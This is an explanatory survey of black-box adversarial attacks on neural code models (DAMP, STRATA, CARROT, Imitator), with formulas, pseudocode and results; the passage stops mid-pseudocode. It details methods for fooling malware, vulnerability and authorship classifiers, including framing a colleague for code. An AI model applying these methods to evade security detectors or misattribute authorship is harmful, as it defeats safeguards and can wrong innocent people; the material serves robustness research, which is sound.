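# Black-box adversarial attacks on neural models of source code: how they work and how to compare them fairly

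## What it means to attack a code model through its predictions

A neural model of source code is a neural network that takes program text and returns a prediction about it, such as a name for a function, the code's likely author, or whether the code contains a security hole. Researchers train these models on large collections of existing code, and much of what the models learn is statistical, such as which words people tend to use in sorting routines and where. An adversarial attack rewrites a program so that the model's prediction changes but the program still does the same thing when it runs. A black-box attack finds the rewrite by submitting programs to the model and using its predictions to choose what to change next, without looking inside the model.

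The model under attack, called the victim model, has finished training, and the attacker cannot alter it. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, separates attacks on a finished model from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training so that the model misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) calls changes to the input of a finished model "evasion attacks".

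Some of this research assumes a malicious attacker. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, describe a developer who gets malicious code past a malware classifier. Other work is closer to software testing. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, point out that programmers routinely rename variables without ill intent and that naming conventions vary between teams, so a model that fails under renaming may well fail in ordinary use. A tester usually knows the correct answer for every program, but a real attacker may not.

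### The tasks

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Method naming | the body of a method, without its name | a name, such as `reverseArray` |
| Functionality classification | a whole program | the exercise it solves, from a fixed list |
| Clone detection | two pieces of code | whether they do the same thing |
| Vulnerability detection | one function | vulnerable or not |
| Authorship attribution | one program | its author, from a fixed list |
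| Code summarization | one function | a short description in English |
| Variable misuse | code with one variable blanked out | the variable that belongs in the gap |

In the benchmark that Wen and colleagues built, functionality classification assigns a program to one of 250 programming exercises, and authorship attribution assigns it to one of 66 Python programmers. Clone detection and vulnerability detection are yes-or-no questions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer. The two are equivalent on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but not on functionality classification, which has 249.

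The victims' accuracy before any attack also varies a good deal. The three pre-trained models in that benchmark each got more than 92% of the exercises right, but only 62% to 64% of the vulnerability labels. The vulnerability results are not far above guessing between two labels, and an uncertain prediction is presumably easier to change.

Summarization has no fixed list of answers, so an attack needs a threshold for when a prediction counts as changed. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, count an attack as successful when the new summary scores zero on BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences it shares with a reference summary. For clone detection, they edit only the first of the two programs.

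### How the usual victims take in code

Most of these models start from either a list of tokens (the words and symbols of the program) or an abstract syntax tree, which a parser builds from the code. The tree's leaves are names and constants, and its inner nodes are constructions such as assignments and loops.

The code2vec model works on paths through a method's syntax tree. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of `x = 7`, which yields the leaf `x`, the route up to the assignment and down to the number, and the leaf `7`. The model looks up a learned vector for each of these three parts and merges them into one vector per path. It then averages the vectors for all the paths in the method, using learned weights that give some paths far more influence than others, and compares the result with a vector for every label it knows to produce a probability for each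 label. The lookup table has one row for each whole name that occurred in training, so renaming `x` swaps one row for another in every path that starts or ends at that variable.

Graph networks keep the tree and add edges to it. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, connect each token to the next one, each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it, and each assigned variable to the variables on the right-hand side. Their model, a gated graph neural network or GGNN, gives every node v a vector h(v), and then updates all the nodes together for eight rounds:

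h(v) ← GRU( h(v), sum of W·h(u) over all edges from u to v )

Here W is a learned matrix, with a different one for each type of edge, and GRU is a recurrent unit that combines the incoming sum with the node's current state. A node's starting vector comes partly from its name, split into words, so `classTypes` becomes "class" and "types". The versions that Yefet and colleagues attacked use the name's individual characters instead. Either way, renaming a variable changes the starting vectors of its nodes, and the effect spreads along the edges.

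In a GGNN, the message along an edge depends only on the sending node u and the edge type. *GNN-FiLM* (Brockschmidt, 2019) makes it depend on the receiving node v as well. The message becomes γ·W·h(u) + β, where the network computes γ and β from h(v), and γ scales each feature separately. When γ is zero, the message contains no information from the sending node.

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, are older and simpler. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, in order, and carries a state from each to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. Alon and colleagues compared code2vec with earlier methods, including LSTMs.

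Pre-trained transformers also start from a sequence of tokens, but they relate every token to every other at once. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trained a model of the same name, with 125 million parameters, to restore hidden tokens in functions paired with their documentation, where 15% of the tokens were hidden. A user then trains the model a little further on a specific task. For classification, the vector at a special marker in front of the sequence represents the whole input.

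*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) adds data flow, a graph that records where each variable's value comes from. The model appends the variables to the token sequence, and one variable can use information from another only where the graph has an edge between them. Renaming doesn't change those edges, so the graph is a stable signal, but the names are still part of the input and the model may rely on them instead. CodeT5 has an encoder that processes the code and a decoder that writes the output token by token, which suits it to summarization. These differences also determine which attacks can run on which victim models.

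### The formal definition

Let M be the victim model and P a program. A second program P′ is an adversarial example for M if

behaviour(P′) = behaviour(P) and M(P′) ≠ M(P).

For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer y* in advance, and the second condition becomes M(P′) = y*. Wen and colleagues add a third requirement, that P′ keep the syntactic structure of P. Renaming meets this requirement because it doesn't change the shape of the tree. Yefet and colleagues also add unused variables, which the third requirement would rule out, whereas the two-part definition allows both changes.

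The definition compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the correct label. If the victim misclassified P, an edit that corrected the prediction would satisfy both conditions. Researchers therefore normally attack only programs that the victim originally classified correctly, so any changed label is wrong.

Preserving behaviour is the harder part, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. Attacks therefore rely on semantics-preserving transformations, which are edits that should preserve behaviour by construction. Yefet and colleagues only rename local variables and add dead code, since neither requires analysing what the program means. Reordering statements does require analysis, to establish that the statements are independent. Duan and colleagues do reorder statements, but most benchmark programs are isolated snippets that can't be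 run, so they check the syntax of every program, run the code only where a runnable test set exists, and do not claim formal equivalence.

### Why code is not like an image

Adversarial examples first became well known in image recognition. The attacker changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that most damages the prediction. The result is still a valid image, and a person doesn't notice the change.

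A program can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A variable is either named `count` or named something else. The network typically represents a name as a row number in a table, and Yefet and colleagues note that the derivative with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. Anyone who reads the code can also see every edit. A "small" change therefore has to be defined differently, for instance as one renamed variable or one added line. Researchers also care about naturalness, meaning how closely the changed code resembles code a developer would write.

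The altered program must also compile and run as before. A reader can understand an English sentence with a misspelt word, but a Java compiler rejects a file if the attack renames a variable at its declaration and misses a later use. The new name must not be a reserved word or clash with another name in the same scope. Some clashes are worse than a compiler error because the program still compiles but behaves differently.

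Renaming local variables doesn't change how a program runs, so the attacker has an enormous number of harmless edits to choose from. A single renaming also changes the input everywhere the variable occurs. English synonyms are scarcer and tend to shift the meaning.

### What the attacker gets back

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. For attacks on a trained model, the most important assumption is what output the model returns to the attacker.

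White-box access gives the attacker the most information, because the attacker can read the victim's weights and compute gradients. A single gradient with respect to the input estimates how much switching to each name in the vocabulary would help the attack. DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), by Yefet and colleagues, works this way. It is often listed among black-box attacks and used as a baseline for them, but Yefet and colleagues call it white-box because it needs gradients from the victim or from a similar model.

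Under score-based access the weights are out of reach, and each query, meaning one call to the victim, returns a probability for every class. The attacker can then compute how much one edit cost the correct answer y:

Δ = p(y | P) − p(y | P′)

This difference is a rough substitute for the gradient. It measures the effect of one edit per query, while the gradient estimates the effects of all edits together, but it does show when an edit has helped without changing the prediction. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same, but the attacker knows to continue from that edit. The attacker can also rank variables by blanking out each one in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. Duan and colleagues assume this level of access for classifiers and search for the program that makes p(y | P′) as low as possible.

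With label-only access, the attacker sees the victim's predicted class but not its probability, so an edit that lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.60 looks the same as one that does nothing. The attacker can test whether a particular program changes the predicted class, but it needs luck or guidance from a source other than the victim's scores to find programs worth testing.

A summarization model returns text without probabilities, but an attacker with a reference summary can score the text against it and watch the score fall. Duan and colleagues do this with reference summaries from the benchmark. An outsider attacking a commercial service would not normally have those summaries, but Duan and colleagues say they aim to test robustness under controlled conditions, not to demonstrate an attack on a live system.

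In the most restrictive setting, the attacker cannot query the victim at all. It can still build adversarial examples against a substitute model that it owns and send them to the victim unchanged, hoping they transfer. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) sets up such a case. The attacker plants rewritten code in the collection that a code search engine indexes, hoping it will rank among the top results for a chosen query. The attacker has full access to a substitute model and can compute its gradients, but the search engine may use a different model, and the attacker cannot check the result beforehand. An attacker that can make some queries can do better by training the substitute on the victim's answers. Chen and colleagues describe this as model extraction, and it gives the attacker an approximate white-box copy of the victim.

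### The query loop on a small Java program

Wen and colleagues illustrate renaming with a Java program that reads a list of integers, counts how many times each can be divided by 2, and prints the smallest count. The victim assigns the program to the exercise "Shift only". If the attacker renames one local variable from `count` to `nil`, the program behaves the same, but the victim assigns it to a different exercise, "\*3 or /2".

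An attack with score-based access could arrive at this edit in the following way. It first queries the victim with the original program and records the label and its probability. It then chooses one of the program's six local variables (`sc`, `N`, `count`, `i`, `a` and `temp`), either at random or after using some queries to rank them. Suppose it chooses `count` and draws the replacement `nil` from its candidate pool, the set of names it may use. The edit is legal because `nil`, unlike `null`, is not a reserved word in Java, and nothing else in the program has that name. The attack replaces all four occurrences of `count`: the declaration, the comparison, the assignment and the print statement. It queries the victim with the new version, gets a different label, and stops.

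Most attempts do not end so quickly. Had the label stayed the same, the attack would have looked at the probability, kept the edit if it lowered the score of "Shift only" and otherwise discarded it, and gone on to another name or another variable. In outline:

```
best = P
while queries remain:
    choose a place in best
    Q = best with one allowed change at that place
    query the victim with Q
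    if M(Q) differs from M(P): stop, success
    if Q lowers the score of the original label: best = Q
stop, failure
```

With label-only access, the attacker sees no confidence scores and so cannot check the second "if". The loop then becomes trial and error unless something else guides the search.

The choice of edits matters because the attacker has a query budget, a limit on the number of calls it may make per program. If each of the six variables can keep its name or take one of 30 others, this short program has 31⁶ versions, or nearly 890 million, including those in which two names clash. No attack can query them all, so a search algorithm decides which to try and which to keep. This algorithm is the most visible difference between black-box attacks. A greedy search, as in the outline above, keeps only improvements. Other algorithms sometimes accept a worse version to escape a dead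 end, or keep a population of versions and recombine them.

The same loop can be used with edits other than renaming. Duan and colleagues first use a version of it to try structural edits proposed by a large language model, which insert lines, rewrite control structures or reorder statements. They change variable names only if the structural edits have not changed the prediction.

Running the loop on every program in a test set gives the attack success rate, or ASR:

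ASR = programs on which the attack finds an adversarial example ÷ programs attacked

The denominator normally contains only programs that the victim first got right, though researchers do not all agree on what belongs in the numerator.

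## DAMP: renaming variables by following gradients

DAMP, an attack that Yefet and colleagues published in 2019, renames one local variable in a program or adds one unused variable. It computes the new name from the victim model's gradients. DAMP uses these gradients to adjust the input until the model's prediction is wrong, leaving the weights unchanged, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights until predictions improve.

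### From a name to a gradient

The prediction has no useful derivative with respect to a name's row number in code2vec's table of vectors, so DAMP represents the name as a one-hot vector v, which has a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. Multiplying v by the table picks out the same row, so the prediction stays the same. But the attacker can now calculate how the prediction would change if another name's entry rose slightly above 0.

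The measure of that response is the loss J(θ, c, y), the quantity that training minimises. It is low when a model with weights θ gives label y a high probability for code c. For a targeted attack, DAMP treats the chosen wrong label, y_bad, as if it were correct and takes one step:

v′ = v − η · ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)

The gradient ∇J is taken with respect to v, and η is the step size. Subtracting the gradient moves v in the direction that lowers the loss for the wrong label, which makes that label more probable. The result v′ has a score for every name in the vocabulary, so it is no longer one-hot. DAMP picks the name with the highest score.

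An untargeted attack starts from the correct label y and reverses the sign:

v′ = v + η · ∇J(θ, c, y)

This step makes the correct label less probable.

One backward pass through the network is enough to score the whole vocabulary. Let x be the vector that the model looks up for the variable, and let e(j) be the row for name j. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for name j is the dot product

e(j) · ∂J/∂x

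Computing ∂J/∂x takes the most work, but the result is the same for every name, so scoring each further name takes only one dot product. The scores are estimates based on a linear approximation of the loss, which isn't accurate for a change as large as replacing one name with another. DAMP therefore runs the victim model on the renamed program to check whether the prediction changed.

An attacker could instead take the gradient with respect to x, move x a little, and find the name whose vector is nearest to the result. Yefet and colleagues decided against this because the nearest name is not necessarily the best for the attack.

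### A small example

The paper includes a Java method that sorts an array, which the code2vec model names `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Suppose the attacker wants to make the model predict `contains` by renaming the variable `array`, and the vocabulary has only four names. The gradients in this table are invented, and η is 1.

| Name | v | Gradient for `contains` (invented) | v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
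| `array` | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| `ttypes` | 0 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| `count` | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| `index` | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

`ttypes` has the highest score, so the attack replaces every occurrence of `array` with `ttypes` and runs the victim model again. In the real experiment, DAMP found this renaming, and code2vec then predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%.

The step size η has to be large enough for a new name to outscore the current one. With η at 0.1, the current name, `array`, would still score 0.92, while `ttypes` would reach only 0.21.

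An untargeted attack needs the gradient of the loss for `sort`. If its four entries were −0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.1 (also invented), adding them to v would give 0.8, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.1, and the attack would try `count`.

### Repeated steps and the search over names

When the first new name fails, DAMP computes a new gradient from the renamed program and takes another step. It can also try several of the highest-scoring names at each step. This is a breadth-first search whose width is the number of names to try at each step and whose depth is the number of steps. On code2vec both were 2. If the search expands every candidate, it produces two renamed programs in the first step and four more in the second. The attack fails if none of them produces the wanted label, and there may be no single renaming that does.

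DAMP checks that a new name doesn't collide with one already in the program. It also renames the same variable at every step of the search, so the final program differs from the original in at most one name.

The dead-code variant keeps the existing names. It declares an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then applies the same steps to that name. Adding `int upperhexdigits` to the sorting method made code2vec predict `escape` with a probability that rounded to 100%. Yefet and colleagues found in preliminary tests that placing the declaration elsewhere in the method worked about as well.

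On the character-based versions of GGNN and GNN-FiLM, the attack chooses individual characters, so it can invent names that never occurred in training. In one C# example, it renamed `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and GGNN filled a gap in a different method with `SourceType` when the right answer was `DestinationType`. The two variables have the same type, so the program would still compile with the wrong one.

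In principle, the method applies to any network that is differentiable with respect to its input, but transformers that split names into pieces raise further difficulties.

### The experiments

Yefet and colleagues obtained the trained victim models from their developers. They attacked code2vec on method naming, using test methods from Java-large, which contains more than 16 million methods from popular GitHub projects. They attacked GGNN and GNN-FiLM on the variable-misuse task, using C# code from 29 projects. For both tasks, they attacked only programs for which the model's original prediction was correct, and they excluded methods with no variable to rename from the Java test set.

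The paper reports robustness, the share of programs on which the attack fails. Subtracting that from 100% gives these success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Victim | Change | DAMP | Random alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | rename a variable | 94.0% | 65.9% |
| code2vec | add an unused variable | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| GGNN | rename a variable | 42.0% | 3.8% |
| GNN-FiLM | rename a variable | 16.5% | 4.4% |

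The "up to 94%" in the paper's abstract is the first row, which covers one victim model and one kind of edit. The random baseline draws names from the training vocabulary on code2vec and changes characters at random on the graph networks. Every baseline had as many tries as DAMP.

Random names fooled code2vec on about two thirds of the programs. This attack needs only a list of names and the victim's predicted labels, so it amounts to a label-only black-box attack. Using the gradient raises the success rate by 28 percentage points. On GGNN, almost all of the success depends on the gradient, perhaps because random strings of letters make poor candidates.

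Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons why code2vec is much easier to fool. It has fewer layers and far more parameters than the graph networks, and it chooses among about 200,000 method names, while the variable-misuse task has only two to five candidates. They did not test these explanations separately, and the programming language and the task changed along with the model. The two graph networks are easier to compare because both solved the same task on the same data. GNN-FiLM was more robust, even though DAMP took ten steps against it and only three against GGNN. Its messages depend on the receiving node as well as the sending node, which may make it less sensitive to one strange name.

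Targeted attacks were harder. For code2vec, the researchers randomly chose ten target labels from those that occurred at least 10,000 times in training. Renaming succeeded on 89.6% of programs when the target was `mergeFrom`, which is the source of the "up to 89%" figure. The success rate was 51.6% for the next best target, `init`, and 17.2% for the worst, `clear`. The average over the ten labels was about 39%. With an unused variable, the success rate was 77.4% for `mergeFrom` and never above 23% for any other label. On the variable-misuse task, targeted renaming worked on 31.0% of programs for GGNN and 12.4% for GNN-FiLM.

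A simple counting method came close to these results. The paper calls it TFIDF, and it scores each name v by how strongly the training data associates it with the target label:

score(v) = times v occurs under the target label ÷ times v occurs at all

TFIDF succeeded on 91.0% of programs when the target was `mergeFrom`, slightly more than DAMP. It also beat DAMP on `size`, `value` and `run`, but it averaged about 28% over the ten targets, so DAMP was better overall. Still, the paper's highest targeted success rate is for a label that an attacker could force without gradients. In the untargeted test, TFIDF succeeded on 46.5% of programs, less than random names did.

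DAMP often chooses names that are out of place, and a defender can exploit this. One defence in the paper finds the variable whose vector lies farthest from the average of the other names and constants in the method, and hides it from the model if the distance exceeds a threshold. With this defence, untargeted renaming succeeded on about 26% of programs instead of 94%. On the programs that the undefended model got right, the defence lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 100 to about 98. However, the experiment assumed that the attacker had no access to the defence. An attacker that knew about it could look for names that stay under the threshold.

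The victim models are all old (GGNN for code dates from 2017, code2vec from 2018 and GNN-FiLM from 2019), and none is a pre-trained transformer. The figures describe only these models, so 94% is not DAMP's success rate against code models in general.

### Why DAMP appears among black-box attacks

Yefet and colleagues describe DAMP as a white-box attack. They knew of no existing baselines for their task, and DAMP became an early reference point that later researchers had reason to compare their attacks with, even when those attacks had less access to the model. Such comparisons need care because a higher success rate for DAMP may reflect only its greater access.

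DAMP can also use gradients from a model similar to the victim, so it might be usable in the black-box setting. An attacker could train a substitute model on the victim's outputs, run DAMP on the substitute, and send the resulting programs to the victim. Yefet and colleagues mention this in a footnote and cite work on training such substitutes, but they did not test it. They also found no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same dataset, for instance from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, which makes the approach less promising.

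Edits carried over from one program to another on the same victim model in only a few cases. For example, the declaration `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` for several unrelated methods. An attacker who found such a line could reuse it without computing more gradients.

### Choosing the place as well as the name

DAMP optimises the new name but has no comparable method for choosing where in the program to make the change. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to more kinds of edit, including inserting print statements and try-catch blocks. Each edit leaves a hole in the program, which a version of DAMP's gradient step fills with a word. The attack still picks the edits and their locations at random.

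Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimise the location too. They write the altered program as

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

where P lists the program's tokens, z marks the places to change, and u holds the replacement for each place. The attacker may change at most k places. Since z and u consist of zeros and ones, the method temporarily allows values in between, improves them by gradient descent, and then samples a real program from the result. Their best version reached about one and a half times the success rate of the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The victim was a sequence-to-sequence network, an older design than today's transformers, that summarised Java and Python code. This is a white-box attack as well, because the gradients for both z and u come from the victim.

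### STRATA: replacing the gradient with word statistics

TFIDF's good results suggest that an attacker who knows the training data can sometimes do without gradients. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) uses that kind of information to attack code2seq, a 2019 model that processes paths through the syntax tree, as code2vec does, but splits names into words and generates its output one word at a time. Code2seq represents a name by adding the vectors of its first five words and ignoring any others.

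The attack depends on the length of these word vectors, also called their L2 norm. Springer and colleagues found that words rare in the training data have short vectors, and that vectors get longer as words become more common, except that the most common words also have short vectors. This is partly because training updates a word's vector only when the word occurs. About 90% of the vectors barely moved from their random starting values.

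DAMP's dot product offers one reason why length would matter to an attacker. For a given ∂J/∂x, a longer vector e(j) can produce a larger change in the loss. STRATA doesn't know which direction would do the most damage, so it tries to make the change as large as possible and relies on the prediction being wrong afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Pick one local variable at random.
2. Pick a word at random from a list of words likely to have long vectors.
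3. Repeat the word five times to form the new name, as in `totalTotalTotalTotalTotal`, and rename the variable.

Five copies of the same word have the same vector, so their sum is five times as long as the original vector, while the vectors of five different words would partly cancel out. The attack then stops without checking whether it succeeded.

The source of the word list determines what access the attacker needs. Springer and colleagues tested these options on a victim model trained on Java-large. Before the attack, its F1 score, which here reflects how well the words in the predicted names match the correct ones, was 0.608.

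| How the attacker builds the list | Access needed | F1 after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longest vectors in the victim | the victim's table of word vectors | 0.360 |
| Commonest words in the victim's training data | word counts for that data | 0.388 |
| Longest vectors in a substitute model | another Java dataset and a code2seq model trained on it | 0.361 or 0.373 |
| Commonest words in another dataset | the other dataset, plus a substitute model to set the length of the list | 0.392 or 0.397 |

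The first option is white-box, even though it uses no gradients. Springer and colleagues call the second black-box, but it assumes knowledge of the training data that an outsider would rarely have. They also chose the length of the list, 10,000 words for Java-large, by trying many values and keeping the one that lowered the victim's test score most. An attacker would have to query the victim to do the same. The options in the last two rows avoid this by choosing the length on the substitute, so the attacker needs to know only that the victim is a code2seq model for Java. These options lost surprisingly little effectiveness, even though the two scores in each row come from two smaller Java datasets that don't overlap with Java-large. Word frequencies are probably similar across large collections of Java code.

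Much of the damage comes from repeating the word. Repeating a word drawn from the entire vocabulary lowered the score to 0.488. A single word from the list of long vectors gave 0.542, no better than the 0.536 for a single word from the entire vocabulary. In a separate count on the same victim, repeated words from the frequency list changed 84.5% of predictions, compared with 77.3% for repeated words from the entire vocabulary. The list helps mostly when its words are repeated, which produces names that any reader of the code would notice.

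According to its abstract, STRATA outperforms gradient-based methods with less information and computation. The gradient-based results come from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who trained their own code2seq model on Java-small, a collection of about 700,000 methods. STRATA was tested on a model trained separately on the same data.

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
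| Gradient-based renaming | 0.414 | 0.389 | 93.9% |
| Gradient-based try-catch insertion | 0.414 | 0.336 | 81.2% |
| Gradient-based print statement | 0.414 | 0.312 | 75.3% |
| Gradient-based, worst edit for each program | 0.414 | 0.246 | 59.4% |
| STRATA, vector length | 0.425 | 0.316 | 74.4% |
| STRATA, word frequency | 0.425 | 0.328 | 77.2% |

STRATA clearly beats gradient-based renaming, the attack with the most similar kind of edit. Its white-box version beats the print-statement attack by less than one percentage point in the share remaining, and its frequency version does worse than that attack. Both versions are much weaker than the attack that picks the worst edit for each program. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the stronger attack allows larger changes than renaming. They did not run DAMP itself, so the paper gives no direct evidence that STRATA is stronger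 than DAMP.

The claim about computation is easier to accept. After less than five minutes of preparation, STRATA altered 20,000 programs within seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, while the gradient-based method took several hours. Training a model to resist gradient-based renaming also did not protect it from STRATA. The gradient attack lowered that model's F1 score from 0.367 to 0.342, while STRATA lowered it to 0.240.

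An attacker can use STRATA for a targeted attack by repeating the word they want in the predicted name. With words from the frequency list, this worked on 35.6% of attempts against the Java-large victim model, compared with 3.9% for words from the entire vocabulary. The test was easier than DAMP's because the word only had to appear somewhere in the predicted name.

The method may not extend far beyond code2seq. Springer and colleagues also tried it on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the tokens in both directions. The same relation between frequency and vector length held, but words with long vectors did no more damage than random ones. They suspect code2seq is unusually vulnerable because it adds the word vectors together, but they say they don't have the full explanation.

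### CARROT: a baseline with and without gradients

Later black-box papers also use CARROT as a baseline, an attack from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) by Huangzhao Zhang, Zhiyi Fu and colleagues. Its access level is easy to get wrong because the name covers several attacks, but its main form uses gradients. Chen and colleagues contrast it with MHM, an earlier attack that only renames identifiers. They explain that CARROT accepts any equivalent rewriting that the grammar allows, and uses gradients to guide its search and reduce the computation. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) classifies CARROT, DAMP and the attack by Srikant and colleagues as white-box methods, and describes all three as impractical against closed models such as ChatGPT.

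CARROT also has variants that need no gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) lists four variants in total, which either rename variables or insert dead code, using gradients or at random. The paper presents a black-box attack called GraphCodeAttack and uses I-RW, the variant that renames variables at random, as a black-box baseline. It describes I-RW as the top performer against transformers. If that ranking covers all four variants, gradients gave CARROT no advantage on those models. Either way, I-RW's success rate measures random renaming, so readers can't use it to judge CARROT's gradient-guided search.

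## Imitator: searching sequences of style changes with Monte Carlo tree search

Imitator is a black-box attack on models that identify a program's author from its coding style. It rewrites loops, data types, output calls and names until the victim model attributes the program to someone else. It needs no gradients and uses the victim's scores to decide which rewrites to combine. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes it as the first black-box attack on this task. The name comes from the paper's published code, *Source Code Imitator*. Imitator automates what C and C++ programmers tried to do by hand in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno, 2018), which asked them to forge each other's style.

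The attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack only has to make the model attribute the code to the wrong person, which is enough for a programmer who wants to publish anonymously. A targeted attack is harder because it has to make the model attribute the code to a particular person, such as a colleague whom a malware developer wants to blame. In both cases the attacker has score-based access and doesn't know the training data, the features or the learning algorithm.

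Quiring and colleagues attacked two attribution methods. The first, from *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015), passes features of a program's tokens and syntax tree to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the author. The second, by Abuhamad and colleagues (2018), passes only token features to an LSTM, and is the only one of the two that uses a neural network.

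### Why the attack can't follow a gradient

Both methods first convert a program P into a list of numbers φ(P), its feature vector. One number might reflect how often `int` occurs, and another how often one kind of syntax tree node is the direct child of another. Even if an attacker could calculate a change δ such that the victim would attribute φ(P) + δ to the target author, they would still need a program with those features, and φ can't be inverted to produce one. There may be no such program, because the numbers may describe a syntax tree that C++'s grammar doesn't allow.

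The attacker can't adjust one feature at a time either. Quiring and colleagues give the example of a short function that declares `int b;` and assigns a value to `b` three lines later. Moving the declaration down to the assignment changes both how often `b` occurs and the part of the syntax tree around the assignment. The random forest's features include word frequencies weighted by how rare each word is across programs (TF-IDF), and this weighting spreads a small edit over many more features. Quiring and colleagues call this two-way mismatch between source code (the "problem space") and features the problem-feature space dilemma.

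Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned the mismatch into a formula. If T is the sequence of edits that the attacker applies, then

φ(T(P)) = φ(P) + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects, meaning all the other features that had to change to keep the program valid. The side effects differ from program to program, the attacker generally can't compute them in advance, and they may help or hurt the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful δ must exist for an attack on real programs to be possible, but that its existence isn't enough. An attack is guaranteed if the attacker also has edits that can produce every permitted change in the features. That is roughly true of pixels in an image but not of source code.

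DAMP largely avoids the problem because it changes one name, and every entry in its one-hot vector stands for a name the attacker could type. No entry stands for replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. The random forest also has no useful gradient, because each of its decision trees compares features with thresholds and the output stays constant until some feature crosses one. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for code models in general, and notes that black-box attacks handle it with gradient-free optimisation. Imitator does this by editing the program and looking at the scores.

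The simplest search of this kind is greedy search, also called hill climbing. Quiring and colleagues rejected it because a single transformation often leaves the score unchanged. This could happen in a random forest, where a decision tree may test a second feature only after the first has crossed its threshold, so two edits together can change a vote that neither would change alone. Imitator therefore evaluates sequences of edits.

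### The transformations

Imitator has 36 transformations in five families. Edits that work in both directions, such as converting a C++ string to a character array and back, usually count as two.

| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 5 | turn `for` into `while`; move a block into a new function |
| Declarations | 14 | widen `int` to `long`; replace a C++ string with a character array |
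| API use | 9 | print with `printf` instead of `cout`; read from a file instead of standard input |
| Templates | 4 | rename variables; add includes, global declarations or type aliases that the target uses |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | add or remove optional braces; add `return 0` to the main function |

The template transformations imitate the target author most directly. If the attacker has other code by that author, Imitator copies the author's habitual names and type aliases. Otherwise it tries common defaults, such as `i`, `j` and `k` for variables. Most of these defaults come from an earlier programming contest.

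Quiring and colleagues left layout, meaning indentation and spacing, out of the families because it is too easy to change. A separate classifier they trained on layout features alone identified 27.5% of the programmers, but only 4.5% after they ran a standard formatting tool on the code. They formatted all the programs in the main experiments so that neither the victims nor the attack could use layout.

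One of the paper's examples begins with a loop that prints an array backwards:

```
for (i = K; i > 0; i--)
    cout << ans[i];
```

The first transformation takes the loop header apart. The starting value moves in front of the loop, and the update moves to the end of the body:

```
i = K;
while (i > 0) {
    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
```

The second edit replaces the C++ output stream with C's `printf`, so the line inside the loop becomes `printf("%lld", ans[i]);`. Together, the two edits made the victim model attribute the code to a different author.

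Even these small edits require some analysis of the program. `printf` needs a format code that matches the type of the value, such as `%lld` for a `long long`. If the program prints decimals, the tool must also find how many digits `cout` was set to show at that point. Imitator gets this information from Clang, a compiler front end for C and C++. The syntax tree provides the types, a table links each declaration to every use of the variable, and a control-flow graph records the order in which statements can run. Imitator uses this graph to find the last precision setting that ran before the print statement.

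Quiring and colleagues designed each transformation to preserve behaviour, then ran the altered programs on the test input the contest supplied for each exercise. In all their experiments, the altered programs gave the same output as the originals. These tests don't prove equivalence, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the API functions behave differently in rare cases, such as when memory runs out. Replacing a C++ string with an array isn't strictly equivalent either, because the array has a fixed size (1,000 characters in their example), while a C++ string can grow.

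### The tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing moves in games, best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible continuations, samples some of them at random, and explores the branches that have given good results more often. In Imitator, the root of the tree is the current version of the program, each edge is one transformation, and each node is the resulting version. The reward is the victim's score for the modified program, presumably the target author's score in a targeted attack. An untargeted attack would instead reward a fall in the true author's score.

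In outline, the attack works like this:

```
root = P
while root does not fool the victim and no limit is reached:
    repeat N times:
        u = select a node below root
        S = random sequences of up to 5 transformations from u
        query the victim with the program at the end of each sequence
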